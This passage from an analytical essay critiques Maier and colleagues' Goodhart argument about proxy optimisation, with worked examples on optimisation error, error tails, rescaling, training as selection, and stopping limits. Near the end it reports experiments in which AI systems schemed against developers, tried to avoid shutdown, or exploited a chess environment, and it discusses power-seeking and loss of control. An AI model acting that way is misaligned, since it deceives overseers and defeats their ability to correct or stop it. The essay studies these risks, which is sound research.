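All three are differences in real-world loss. Suppose a model predicts the same delivery time for every parcel, and its loss is the average squared error in days. Parcels take 10 days on average, but the training sample has unusually many delays and averages 14 days. Training starts from a prediction of 0 and gradually raises it towards 14. A model that used the parcel's destination could lower the real-world loss by a further 9.

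| Prediction when training stops | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 16 | 9 | 34 |
| 10 | 9 | 16 | −16 | 9 |
| 12 | 9 | 16 | −12 | 13 |
| 14 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 25 |

Approximation and estimation error can't be negative, but optimisation error is negative whenever stopping early gives a better model than training to the end. Maier and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that none of the three can be negative. Bottou and Bousquet define optimisation error the same way but don't claim that it is never negative. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) instead measures it on the training sample, where it can't be negative. On that measure, stopping at 12 gives an optimisation error of 4.

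The premise still holds despite this mistake, because the total is never negative and would be zero only by chance. But the mistake hides why stopping early can help. As *EarlyStopping* (2025) explains, each further step of training usually brings a model closer to the truth but also makes it fit more of the noise in its data. Suppose the average of the parcel sample varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 4. On average, training all the way adds 16 to the real-world loss, stopping 86% of the way adds 13.8, and stopping halfway adds 29. If a larger sample reduces the standard deviation to 1, the best stopping point is 99% of the way, so this reason for stopping early almost disappears. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) gives conditions for when early stopping helps and when it doesn't.

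Researchers can sometimes work out a good point to stop training when errors come from noisy data. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a stopping rule by comparing it with the theoretically optimal stopping time. Developers can also test a model by computing its loss on fresh examples, but they can't compute the gap between the loss and what people want.

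A gap of this kind also needn't be harmful. In the parcel example, the fully trained model has an excess loss of 25, but the untrained model, which predicts 0 days, has an excess loss of 109. Neth calls the shortfall from the best achievable state "ideal proxy loss" and the shortfall from the starting state "actual proxy loss". In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, optimising happiness alone from (2, 2) gives an ideal loss of about 2.4 but an actual loss of −0.25, which is a gain. The premise about imperfect training establishes only that ideal proxy loss is above zero.

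The three errors also have different effects. Maier and colleagues point out that limited model size and computing time leave the objective unchanged, whereas unrepresentative data alter it. A vision model that has mostly seen insects on leaves may learn to recognise leaves, and then miss an insect on a bare floor. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Estimation error is therefore like a second flaw in the proxy, while the other two errors are more like limits on optimisation. Of the remedies they propose, a smaller model would increase the approximation error. Stopping training early would leave the training loss higher, but it could raise or lower the optimisation error as they define it.

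### Objectives that miss part of what people want

The second source of discrepancy is the objective itself. Maier and colleagues argue that people disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical, and that their preferences don't settle many unusual cases. Developers also train general-purpose systems in several stages, each with its own objective, and the result is a blend of partly conflicting aims.

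It is hard to imagine a written objective without some flaw of this kind. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any flaw makes the objective rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, but the resulting loss may be tiny.

Maier and colleagues also say that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function, meaning a consistent number for how good each outcome is. This is a problem for the rest of the argument, because without such a function there is no G, and so no discrepancy M − G whose tail can be studied. The tail theorems could still apply to a simplified version of the goal, such as the number of people a system harms, but the use of that version would need its own justification.

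### Does safety require a thin-tailed discrepancy?

Maier and colleagues say that without a description of the discrepancy's tail, or a bound on it, maximising any proxy "may be bound to fail". They don't specify which tails would be safe. One possible rule is that the discrepancy must have a thinner tail than the goal. This roughly fits the case in which El-Mhamdi and Hoang give both the discrepancy and the goal power-law tails.

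Normal distributions provide a counterexample to that rule. Suppose the goal has a standard normal distribution and the error is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error has the thicker tail, exceeding 4 about 700 times as often as the goal does. Yet each extra point of score adds 0.2 to the expected goal, and the top one in a million options by score average 2.2 standard deviations above baseline on the goal.

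A thinner upper tail isn't enough for safety either. When the error depends on the goal, a proxy can also fail by badly underrating the best options, and these negative errors don't appear in the upper tail.

A further problem is that Maier and colleagues define the proxy as M = e^(−loss), which lies between 0 and 1 if the loss can't be negative, as with squared error. The discrepancy ξ can then exceed x only if the goal value G is below 1 − x. For ξ to exceed 1,000, for example, G must be below −999. A heavy upper tail in ξ can therefore come only from extremely bad values of the goal.

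The tail of the discrepancy therefore depends on how many terrible models are in the pool, and does not show whether they score well. Suppose one model in 1,000 is a disaster. Its goal value is minus the harm it does, and the harm exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1, so the average harm is 2. Every other model's goal value equals its proxy score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If disasters are equally common at every score, keeping the top 0.1% of models raises the average goal value from 0.50 to 0.997. If the disasters have the highest scores, the same selection keeps only disasters, and the average goal value is −2. The tail of the discrepancy is practically the same in both cases.

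In the theorems for power-law errors, the threshold rises without limit until only a huge error can carry an option over it. A score with a maximum of 1 can't reach such a threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate about test scores without a long tail, but acknowledge that their theorems don't apply to them because goal and discrepancy are probably dependent.

### The choice of scale

Maier and colleagues remark that one can minimise a loss by maximising any decreasing function of it. The table compares three such functions used as proxies.

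| Loss | e^(−loss) | −loss | 1/loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.001 | 1,000 |

All three proxies rank the models in the same order, so keeping the top 1% selects the same models, with the same average goal value, whichever proxy is used. But the discrepancy between proxy and goal has different tails. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and small losses are spread evenly just above zero. With 1/loss as the proxy, the probability that the discrepancy exceeds x is roughly proportional to 1/x, a very heavy tail. With the other two proxies, the discrepancy has a maximum.

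Rescaling can also make a harmful proxy look safe. In the earlier example where bad options had thicker error tails than good ones, strict selection picked a good option only 1% of the time. Replacing each score with its logarithm makes the discrepancy light-tailed, but selection still picks the same options and does the same harm.

Changing the scale of a score can also change its correlation with quality. Among the three most-cited job applicants at the start, citations and quality had a correlation of −0.91. If applicant F had 6.1 on the citation scale instead of 10, the ranking would be the same, but the correlation would be −0.36. Since El-Mhamdi and Hoang define weak and strong Goodhart by this correlation, which label applies depends partly on the choice of scale.

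The scale of the scores matters under a KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each probability by e^(M/β), so doubling the gaps between scores changes the outcome, and the tail of the reward that developers actually use matters. The outcome of plain selection depends on the average goal value at each selection fraction, which the tail of ξ does not determine.

### A version of the premise without tails

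Maier and colleagues give another reason to expect harm: a proxy may omit things people care about, and optimisation will sacrifice a great deal of those for a small gain in the proxy. This is the mechanism in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of shared resources, and it doesn't depend on tails.

Neth's Actual Balance is the best condition for harm of this kind. It holds if the proxy ignores some feature that is currently above its lowest level, and every achievable state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Each paper now has more than the minimum significance, and if that significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, a process that maximises the proxy and settles in a final state pushes every ignored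 feature to its lowest level, so under Actual Balance people must end up worse off than they started.

Rescaling the goal doesn't affect this condition as long as outcomes stay in the same order. The condition requires only a ranking of outcomes, which can leave some pairs unranked, so it is also easier to apply to people who have no coherent utility function.

The result concerns where optimisation ends, so it doesn't establish how soon the decline begins. It also assumes that the optimiser can reach the proxy's maximum, but a training run that makes a chatbot's answers longer doesn't drive any feature of the world to its lowest level. The assumption is more plausible for a powerful system that acts in the world with little interference, so this version of the premise relies on claims about what future systems will be able to do.

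### Is training a kind of selection?

Maier and colleagues treat training as keeping the top fraction α of a pool of models, ranked by proxy score, because training makes high-scoring models increasingly likely.

Suppose an untrained network answers 1,000 yes-or-no training questions as if by independent coin flips. Only about one such network in 10¹⁶¹ would get 900 or more right, yet training can reach such scores. If training is a form of selection from untrained networks, it is far stricter than any selection people could do by sampling, so results about very small α may be relevant.

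But training changes one network in small steps rather than drawing networks at random and discarding the bad ones, so its result depends on where it starts and which steps it takes. Suppose that training leads from almost every starting point to an honest solution with a score of 10, but from one starting point in a million to an exploit with a score of 100. A single run then has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the exploit, however long it lasts. Keeping only the top millionth of all runs would yield the exploit every time. Conversely, a series of small improvements can lead training to an exploit that random sampling would almost never find.

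The definition of the pool adds to the problem. Maier and colleagues define it as the distribution of models that a training procedure produces, given its algorithm, starting weights and stopping rule. Keeping the top fraction means running the whole procedure many times and choosing the best results. A developer who trains ten models and releases the best one has an α of 10%. Training a single model for longer replaces the pool with a different one, and the theorems don't cover that change.

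El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave this question open. When discussing overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, they say it is unclear which probability distribution best describes a network's parameters after optimisation. They add that their paper covers only five combinations of goal and discrepancy, and mostly what happens in the limit.

A result about the limit as α tends to zero may not apply to any achievable amount of optimisation. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the decline starts somewhere between the top few per cent and about the top one in 4 million, except with normal errors, where it never starts.

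There may also be more than one turning point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to double descent, a pattern in which a model's loss on new data falls, rises and then falls again as its training loss goes down. If performance on the goal followed a similar pattern, a developer who stopped when it first got worse would miss the later improvement.

A model of selection from a fixed pool also leaves out a system's effects on its surroundings. Maier and colleagues set these effects aside because they consider research on them too preliminary, although they expect the effects to grow as systems become more influential. This omission probably makes their model understate the danger.

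### What follows from not knowing the tails?

Nobody knows the tail of the discrepancy for a general-purpose system, and Maier and colleagues infer that a breaking point "is liable to exist". They go further in their conclusion and call Goodhart failures likely. Maier and Maier likewise write in their forum summary that pushing optimisation too far "likely leads to catastrophic Goodhart failures".

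Not knowing the tail of the error distribution doesn't make a harmful tail likely. The errors could also be normal or exponential, or happen to favour good options, and someone who doesn't know the tail could equally well assume any of these. Calling harm likely requires a reason, based on knowledge of the system, to think that high scores go with bad outcomes. There may be good reasons of this kind, such as omitted features that compete for the same resources, or a system that manipulates its evaluators.

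The best reply is that harm doesn't have to be likely to justify a limit. Suppose further optimisation brings a gain of 1 if the system is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't. Continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 0.1%, and nobody can currently show that it is so low. The theorems support this reply a little by showing that a proxy can track the goal very well over ordinary cases and still fail under strong selection, so a good record is no reason to put the chance near zero. But the argument depends mostly on the size of the loss, which in turn depends on the premise about losing control.

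Irreversibility is a further reason for caution, because people can resume optimising after a pause but can't undo a permanent loss. Suppose continuing to optimise brings a gain of 1 if the system is safe and a loss of 10 if it isn't, and the chance of harm is 5%. The average result of continuing is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If developers could find out whether the system is safe by waiting, and waiting reduced the result by 0.1, they would continue only in the safe case and the average would be 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. Waiting is then better, even though continuing immediately has a positive average. Waiting without learning anything would reduce the average to 0.35.

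This reasoning supports a pause for developers to learn more much more strongly than it supports a permanent limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in real applications, and for a list of the kinds of task that produce them. Maier and colleagues would answer that no such study can settle the matter, since measuring the discrepancy requires knowing the goal. That is true of the whole goal, but people can often judge parts of it afterwards, such as whether a program worked or whether a patient recovered.

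### Two different thresholds

The argument starts with a proxy that stops working and ends with a system that people can't control. To get from one to the other, Maier and colleagues rely on the claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself, gain resources and resist change. They make this step conditional on the claim holding in practice. The power-seeking theorems support the claim only under conditions that trained systems may not meet.

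It also cites experiments in which AI systems schemed against their developers or tried to avoid shutdown, and a study in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 exploited flaws in a chess environment after inferring that they couldn't beat their opponent by legal play. These results are evidence that AI systems sometimes behave in the ways people fear. Measuring how this behaviour depends on the amount of optimisation requires varying that amount while keeping other things equal.

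Even if the claim about agents is right, loss of control has its own threshold, the point at which a system becomes able to defeat human attempts to contain it. The tail theorems concern only the breaking point, which is a separate threshold.

A system that reaches its breaking point before it becomes uncontrollable can serve as a warning. The legal model that Sahoo and Shenk trained passed its breaking point when it stopped giving answers, but it was weak, its failure was obvious and anyone could have discarded it. The dangerous case is a system that becomes uncontrollable while its proxy still seems to work well, because people then have no reason to stop and, later, no means to. A limit meant to prevent this has to restrict what systems are able to do, and people can't work out where to set it by studying the proxy's errors.

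### What would the limit be?

Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity, but they do not derive a value for either limit.

Stopping early with a safety margin requires knowing where the breaking point is, but one of the argument's premises is that nobody can locate it. Developers who stop after that point give up further gains in the proxy and still suffer the harm, while those who stop long before it may lose most of the benefit. The methods that do come with a guarantee require something more, such as a base distribution that people already trust or a known correlation between proxy and goal.

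A limit on model size has less predictable effects. Bottou and Bousquet describe the usual trade-off, in which a smaller family of models has a larger approximation error but a smaller estimation error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that modern neural networks nevertheless tend to do best when they are large enough to fit their training data perfectly. A smaller model also isn't necessarily worse at exploiting a proxy, because some exploits, such as giving longer answers to score higher, take very little capacity to learn.

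According to Maier and colleagues, neural networks tend to learn simple shortcuts, such as recognising insects by the leaves behind them, because this frees capacity for other things. If so, limiting a network's size may even make it rely more on shortcuts. A size limit might plausibly hold back abilities such as long-term planning, however, which makes it better suited to the control threshold than to the breaking point.

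Maier and colleagues call a limit the only option in the absence of a more reliable safeguard, so the case for a limit also depends on the alternatives. One alternative is to spend more on measuring what people want. Neth shows that optimising the true goal instead of the proxy is worthwhile as long as the cost of doing so is no more than the ideal proxy loss. That loss was 5.5 in the two-goods example with logarithms, so even quite expensive measurement would have been worthwhile.

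Another alternative, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop, build a better proxy and start again. People need only notice whether the goal is rising or falling, without measuring it. Neth warns that even this can be hard, because some effects take time to appear and a decline may have other causes, such as a natural disaster or hostile action.

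The two-goods example shows how much a delay in seeing the results can matter. When the system starts at (1, 9) and shifts one unit a day, the goal first declines on day 5. People who see the results at once stop the system that day, with the goal at 3.18. If the results reach them three days late, they stop it on day 8, when the goal is back at its starting value of 2.20. With a delay of four days, the goal has fallen to −2.30 by the time they stop it.

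If the system shifted only a quarter of a unit a day, a delay of four days would do very little harm. The decline would begin on day 17, and people would stop the system on day 21 at (6.25, 3.75), where the goal is 3.15. In this example, limiting how far the system can go before people see the results protects them without reducing the total amount of optimisation. Such a limit is easier to set than a margin around an unknown breaking point, since developers can estimate how long the effects of a change take to appear. It still requires a system that lets people switch it off. Neth considers building one an unsolved problem, but arguably a more tractable one than finding the best proxy for every situation.
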